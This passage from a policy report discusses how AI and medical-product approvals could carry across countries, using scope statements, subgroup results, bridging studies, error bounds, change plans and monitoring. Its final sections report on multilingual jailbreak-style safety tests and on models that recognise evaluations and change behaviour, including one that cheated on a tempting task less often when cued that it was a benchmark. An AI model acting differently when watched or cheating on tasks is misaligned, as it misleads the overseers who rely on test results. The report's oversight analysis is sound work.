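The German official could work out the error rate for apprentices only if the Spanish authority had recorded the right numbers. Requirements like this are easier to arrange before a test than after it, so an approval should carry its conditions from the start. The cases so far suggest what those conditions should be, though only the Canadian platforms and TORTUS went through a regulatory sandbox. The other products had a different kind of approval or none.

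| Case | What changed | How it came to light | Condition most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian crypto platforms | They left the sandbox but kept their waivers | A researcher followed them after exit | Stated scope |
| Upstart's lending model | The economy, then the model | Loans lost more than expected | Limit on changes, monitoring |
| Epic's sepsis model | Hospitals, patients, timing of scores | Researchers tested it on local records | Local study |
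| AI for Scottish mammograms | Software on the X-ray machines | Researchers saw recalls triple | Stated scope, monitoring |
| Google's eye screening in Thailand | Lighting, internet connections, workload | Researchers watched nurses use it | Local study |
| Pulse oximeters | More patients with dark skin than in the tests | Researchers compared readings with blood tests | Results by subgroup |
| ASR artificial hip | Wider use over several years | A national registry counted repeat operations | Monitoring, shared reports |
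| TORTUS's note-taker | Real patients replaced simulated ones | The company tested both | Local study |

Researchers found five of these eight problems, though no approval had required them to look. The last column leaves out two other conditions, a written comparison of the old and new settings and company liability for harm in the new setting, because neither would detect a fault by itself. The comparison shows people where to look, and liability gives the company a reason to look.

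### A stated scope

An approval should state which people, sites, equipment, language and software version it covers. An approval for an eye-screening product might cover version 3.2, used for adults with diabetes, with two named cameras and their current image software, in clinics where a specialist can review a rejected image within a month. A clinic abroad could compare itself with that description in a few minutes. Any use outside it would need new evidence. For products like the Canadian platforms, the approval should also list the rules the regulator has waived.

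American device regulation already works partly this way. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a hypothetical program that analyses skin lesions. Its maker has tested it with one camera for use by primary care staff, and would need a new authorisation to offer it directly to patients.

A scope is easy to write, but a narrow one loses the company customers, so companies will push for broad wording. Nor can anyone list everything that might matter. Before the Scottish upgrade, few buyers would have thought to name the image-processing software on their X-ray machines. And if the scope did list every detail of a clinic, even replacing a light bulb could invalidate the approval. A workable rule is to list whatever affects the system's input or what people do with its output, and to leave the rest to monitoring.

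### Results for each group

If an approval reports results for each group, a regulator abroad can reweight them to fit its own population. The FDA's draft rules for pulse oximeters would require results by skin tone, and Utah's revised contract with Doctronic requires 250 renewals for each group of medicines before supervision decreases. The FDA also asks makers of AI devices how they will detect changes in performance for particular patient groups after an update.

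The main drawback is that the test must be larger. If a regulator wants results for each of six equally common groups to be as precise as they would otherwise be for the whole population, the company needs about six times as many participants. Recruiting enough people from a rare group can take much longer than this sixfold increase suggests.

Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If a system works equally well for everyone and a researcher checks 20 groups separately at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look worse by luck. Publishing results for very small groups can also reveal who was in them. It is therefore better to choose a few groups before the test, each for a reason. For example, age matters in eye screening because older people have more cataracts, and skin tone matters for any device that shines light through a finger.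 The results should include the number of people in each group, so that readers can tell an error rate based on 20 people from one based on 2,000.

### Which differences matter

Most differences between two countries are irrelevant to any given product. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, describe a method for identifying those that matter. They call a result transportable if it can be calculated for a new population by combining experiments in the old population with observations of the new one, without running new experiments there.

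Their main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures how well a treatment works at each age. The aim is to work out how well it would work in New York, where people are older on average. The diagram contains the words "age", "treatment" and "outcome". An arrow runs from age to treatment, because older people seek treatment more often, and both age and treatment have arrows to outcome. A square marked S represents whatever makes the two cities different, and has an arrow to age.

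There is no arrow from S to outcome. Leaving it out is an assumption that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. If that is true, the New York result is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

where the sum runs over every age z. The asterisk marks New York, y is the outcome, and do(x) means that the researchers assigned treatment x instead of letting people choose it. In words, take the result for each age in Los Angeles and weight it by the share of New Yorkers who are that age. Suppose the treatment works for 60% of younger people and 30% of older people. If 80% of people in Los Angeles are young, it works for 54% there. If half of New Yorkers are young, it works for 45% in New York.

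This is the same reweighting as before, but the diagram also shows when not to do it. Suppose the trial recorded how well people spoke a language instead of their age. Fluency doesn't affect how well the treatment works, but older people tend to be more fluent. Suppose also that both cities are half young and half old, so the treatment works for 45% of people in each. In Los Angeles only the older half are fluent, while in New York people learn sooner and 80% are fluent. Reweighting by fluency would predict a success rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36% in New York, when the correct figure is the unadjusted 45%. We can't tell from the fluency data which figure to use, because New York could also have more fluent people because it had more old people, and then an adjustment would be needed.

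For a portable approval, the company would draw a diagram like this for its product, and the new regulator would look at where the arrows from S go. Some differences need no action. If New Yorkers are merely more willing to take the treatment, the result for those who take it still holds, because the trial assigned treatment at random. Other differences require reweighting the results. But if S points directly to the outcome, as it would if an apprenticeship predicted job performance differently in Germany and Spain, reweighting the Spanish results won't help, and someone has to collect German ones.

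Regulators currently make a much cruder comparison. Reid's *MHRA Update*, a set of slides from the MHRA, explains that the agency chose which countries' device approvals to rely on partly by how similar their populations, market sizes and approval rules were to Britain's. This compares countries once for all devices, and it includes market size, which has no bearing on whether an oximeter reads correctly on dark skin.

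A few experts can draw a diagram in a few days, but its conclusions are only as good as their knowledge. Many engineers believed that skin pigment would cancel out of an oximeter's reading, so they would have left out the arrow from skin colour to the reading, and the diagram would then have supported using the device anywhere. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method depends on knowing roughly where two populations differ. They also note that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Publishing the diagram at least lets others see the assumptions, and anyone who had read the 1990 warning about Black patients on ventilators could have pointed out the missing arrow.

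### A bridging study

Medicines regulators have had a procedure for this since 1998. Before then, they often asked drug companies to repeat many or all of their foreign trials locally, in case people there responded differently. ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), a guideline for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, recommends requiring local trials more selectively.

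The regulator first checks that the foreign evidence meets its own standards, including its definitions of disease. The definition of disease would have been worth checking for the sepsis model too. The regulator then considers whether the results will hold for its own population. Some drugs are more likely than others to act differently in a new population, such as those for which a small change in dose has a large effect, or those broken down by an enzyme that varies genetically. Diet, smoking and medical practice also affect whether the results will hold.

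If the regulator still has doubts, it can ask for a bridging study, a limited study in the new region that allows the foreign results to be applied there. The table simplifies the guideline and gives a possible equivalent for AI.

| Situation | Medicine | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Little reason to expect a difference | No new study | Check the scope, then monitor |
| The population may respond differently, but medical practice is similar and the type of drug is familiar | Short study of a measurable effect of the drug | Run the system silently on local cases with known answers |
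| The dose is in doubt, medical practice differs, or the type of drug is unfamiliar | Controlled clinical trial | Supervised trial with local users |

If the bridging study gives similar results, the regulator can accept the foreign evidence. If a different dose works about as well and as safely, it can often accept the evidence with the new dose. If the study fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company needs more trials. An AI system's cut-off is much like a dose. The Scottish mammography system mostly needed a new cut-off, while the original sepsis model needed replacing.

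Some of the evidence may come from abroad. ICH lets companies study how the body handles a drug in people who represent the new region but live elsewhere. Similarly, volunteers with dark skin in London could provide useful evidence about how an oximeter will perform in Lagos. Nigerian patients in London would provide less useful evidence about a note-taker, because the software also has to work with the way doctors in Lagos speak and the noise in their clinics.

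A government could misuse bridging studies to protect local companies, because the guideline lets regulators with little experience of foreign data ask for one even when a drug is unlikely to act differently. A regulator could make this harder by publishing in advance what result it would accept. ICH expects that one successful trial will usually be enough.

### How many local cases

A small local study can reveal a system that fails often, but it takes a large one to show that serious errors are rare. Suppose each case has the same chance p of a serious error. The chance of seeing none in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

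(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a complication.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
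|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

The second row matches the ICH guideline, which suggests about 300 patients for detecting serious side effects that occur in around 1% of people.

With one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a company would need about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The bound is also higher for smaller groups. If 50 of 500 error-free cases came from one minority, the upper bound is 0.6% overall but 6% for that minority.

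The formula treats each case as a random draw from the population where the system will be used. If a company has 3,000 error-free cases from Spain, the formula limits the error rate there to 0.1%. Suppose 60% of the company's German users will come from a group absent from the Spanish test. Even if the other 40% are just like the Spanish users, the 0.1% limit applies only to them, and the data provide no limit for the 60%. The system is unlikely to fail for everyone in that group, but ruling out an error rate of 5% or 10% takes German cases or some other knowledge about the group.

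The cases also have to be independent. If 3,000 photographs come from 300 patients, and the software tends to fail repeatedly on the same patients, the evidence is closer to 300 cases than 3,000. Somebody also has to know the right answer for each case, because a missed cancer looks like a clean result until the patient becomes ill.

### A limit on changes

A drug stays chemically the same after its bridging study, but a company may update its software a month later. A predetermined change control plan deals with this by getting the regulator's approval for certain changes in advance. According to the FDA, a plan has three parts:

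- **Description of modifications:** what the company intends to change.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop and test each change, and what result counts as a pass.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will reduce the risks.

The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 with the same basic structure (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

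The plan for the skin-lesion program, for example, allows the company to add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The company tests two phones, finds that the program performs as well as before, and releases the update without seeking approval again. Adding a heat-sensing camera would need a new application because the plan doesn't cover it. In another example, a company retrains a ventilator program as its plan allows but checks it against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so this also requires a new application.

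The FDA recommends that a plan state whether each change will be the same everywhere (a global change) or vary between sites or patients (a local change), and which local conditions justify each local change. Local changes are especially useful for portability because they could let a hospital set its own cut-off or retrain a model on its own patients within agreed limits. But a company needs a new FDA authorisation if it changes its model to use data from patients outside the product's intended population and the plan doesn't cover that change.

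A plan can also prevent small losses from adding up. The chain of five products described earlier lost ten points of sensitivity because each one had to match only its predecessor. In one of the FDA's examples, the company instead compares each update with the original device, so the total loss can't exceed the agreed margin.

To get this flexibility, companies have to predict what they will want to change, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific modifications. Upstart would probably have struggled with that in 2022, when it wanted to add many new variables at short notice. In an emergency, the approval could let a company immediately return to an earlier version or tighten a safety limit, then report the change afterwards. Any change that makes the system less cautious would still have to wait for review.

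### Monitoring, shared reports and triggers

Monitoring works best when it combines a fast measure with a slow one. A clinic can count alarms, rejected images or overruled recommendations every week without knowing who was ill. But those counts can look normal while the system misses more disease, so the clinic also needs to check a random sample of the system's results against correct answers from time to time, as the researchers in Tamil Nadu did about once a quarter.

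The approval should state in advance what happens if a monitored number moves too far. The breast screening clinic in the earlier example normally recalls about 18 of the 360 women it screens each week, and that number will usually vary by about four either way by chance. If the clinic investigates whenever weekly recalls reach 31, it will have a false alarm only once every several years, but it will investigate in the first week if an upgrade triples recalls.

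The FDA suggests that companies explain how often they will monitor safety, how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as formal adverse events, and when they would return devices to an earlier version. A portable approval should also require companies to send every serious incident report simultaneously to all the authorities that rely on the approval. This takes little extra work once the company has written the report, and pooled reports make rare faults much easier to find.

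Suspending a product can also hurt people. If a clinic switches off a cancer-detection system after an unlucky week, some women will get their diagnosis later. A strict trigger also gives companies a reason to report fewer incidents. A graduated response would reduce both problems. The first trigger might require an investigation and the second a human check of every result, with suspension reserved for a confirmed serious fault. Companies should face a heavier penalty for failing to report an incident than for having one.

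### Someone liable in the new place

A patient in Lagos who is harmed by software from a company in Oregon may have no practical way to sue. The approval should therefore name a person or company that local courts can reach and that has insurance or enough money to compensate the patient. Some places already require part of this. Foreign device makers need a UK Responsible Person in Britain and a sponsor in Australia, and Utah requires its prescribing companies to have insurance or money set aside.

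Insurance will be expensive for small companies entering small countries, and some will stay away. Liability comes too late for the first people harmed. It can also be very hard to prove that software caused a late diagnosis when a doctor also saw the patient. The hospital may blame the software's maker, who may blame the scanner's maker. Requiring one named party to compensate the patient first, and then letting it recover the money from the others, would spare the patient that dispute. An insurer that expects to pay for errors also has a reason to ask for local results before it sets a price.

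### Products built on language models

Many new products, including TORTUS's note-taker, are built on a general-purpose language model, often one from another company. If the supplier replaces that model, the product can behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. The scope should name the exact version of the underlying model, and the product's maker should have a contract guaranteeing notice of changes and time to test them. The maker can then run a fixed set of test cases on both the old and new versions. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get such terms, and suppliers eventually retire old models, so the plan for changes should include at least one replacement model.

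Language is another likely source of shift. An international expert report found that AI models perform less well in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of government AI institutes, led by Singapore's, tested the safety of two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get around the models' safeguards.

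On average, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language's average was within about 10–15% of English, which is fairly reassuring, but when prompts tried to get around the safeguards in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili, only about half of the responses from at least one of the models were acceptable. On privacy, English did about 8% worse than the best other language with one model and 14% worse with the other.

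These tests covered each language only once, on models that are now old, so the method is more useful than the scores. One lesson for bridging studies is that automated scoring needs local checks. A language model acting as judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. The most common reason was that the judge accepted responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

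Translating a test doesn't always preserve the right answers. Canadian reviewers found that some of the Cantonese prompts no longer tested for misuse under Canadian law. One concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The law causes concept shift here, because refusing to help with the poem on copyright grounds would be wrong in Canada even if it was right in a country where the copyright still applied.

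### When the system recognises the test

Unlike an oximeter, some language models can often detect that they are being tested, and may act differently as a result. According to *EvalDetectBench*, a 2026 benchmark, a model might behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences, so test results could mislead in either direction.

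The evidence so far is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. In the tests, the models worked on long tasks and had to decide what to do when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, and correct and incorrect explanations moved them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

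*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that describes its results as very tentative, reports a different result from a small experiment on another company's model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment tested one line on one task, so it is weak evidence about the model's behaviour in general, but it suggests that an update can change how a system responds to being tested.

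Anthropic reports that in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator would need that information, because the 43% could reflect many trivial changes or a few dangerous ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a paper from October 2026, mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

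A regulator should ask for a measurement of the gap between a system's safety in tests and in ordinary use, based on comparable tasks. These results don't support a standard correction, such as assuming that a system will be twice as unsafe in use as in tests, because the size and direction of the gap seem to depend on the model and how it interprets the test's purpose. For the note-taker, people in the new country could review a random sample of real notes, with the patients' permission. Because the software would be doing its normal work, there would be no artificial test for it to recognise. The review would also check how well the software works with the local language, equipment and working conditions.

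### How much testing is worth the delay

If every country demanded all this for every product, many useful products would arrive late or not at all. ICH similarly warns that extensively repeating trials of medicines can delay new treatments and waste resources. Delays cause harm, though nobody reports it as an incident. In Thailand, a patient who waits another year for eye screening may lose sight that treatment could have saved.

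A rough calculation shows when a local study is worthwhile. Suppose a screening product would find 30 cases a month that the existing service misses, and a local study would delay its use by three months, and so delay 90 diagnoses. Suppose also that, without the study, a serious local fault would go unnoticed for two years and wrongly reassure 50 ill people a month, or 1,200 in total. If a late diagnosis and a false reassurance are equally harmful and the study would certainly find the fault, the study is worth doing when the chance of such a fault is above 90/1,200, or 7.5%. The chance might well be lower than that at a similar hospital with the same equipment, but could easily be higher in a new country with different machines and older patients.

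The amount of testing should therefore depend on how serious an error could be and how large the shift is.

| | Similar people, equipment and language | Important differences |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are minor and reversible | Accept the foreign results and monitor | Reweight the results and check about 100 local cases |
| Errors can cause death or lasting harm | Check about 300–500 local cases silently, then monitor | Run a bridging study large enough for the error rate that the regulator can accept, then start under supervision |

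An acne-cream service that moves to a state with a similar population belongs in the top left of the diagram, while a sepsis alarm that moves to a hospital with sicker patients and different records belongs in the bottom right. The company will usually prefer to call the differences unimportant, so the new regulator should use the diagram and the list of changes to decide whether they matter.

Regulators can also shorten the delay by letting people benefit during the study. In the Thai accuracy trial, patients got a result during their visit while a specialist checked every image. Doctronic's first phase works similarly. The checking takes up specialists' time, but only until enough cases have accumulated.

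Small countries could pool their cases. If ten neighbours with similar equipment and similar numbers of users each contributed 300 cases and found no serious errors, the combined 3,000 cases would put the upper bound on the region's rate of serious errors at 1 in 1,000. Each country's own cases would support a bound of only 1 in 100, so a country that differed from its neighbours in some important way would still need more cases of its own.
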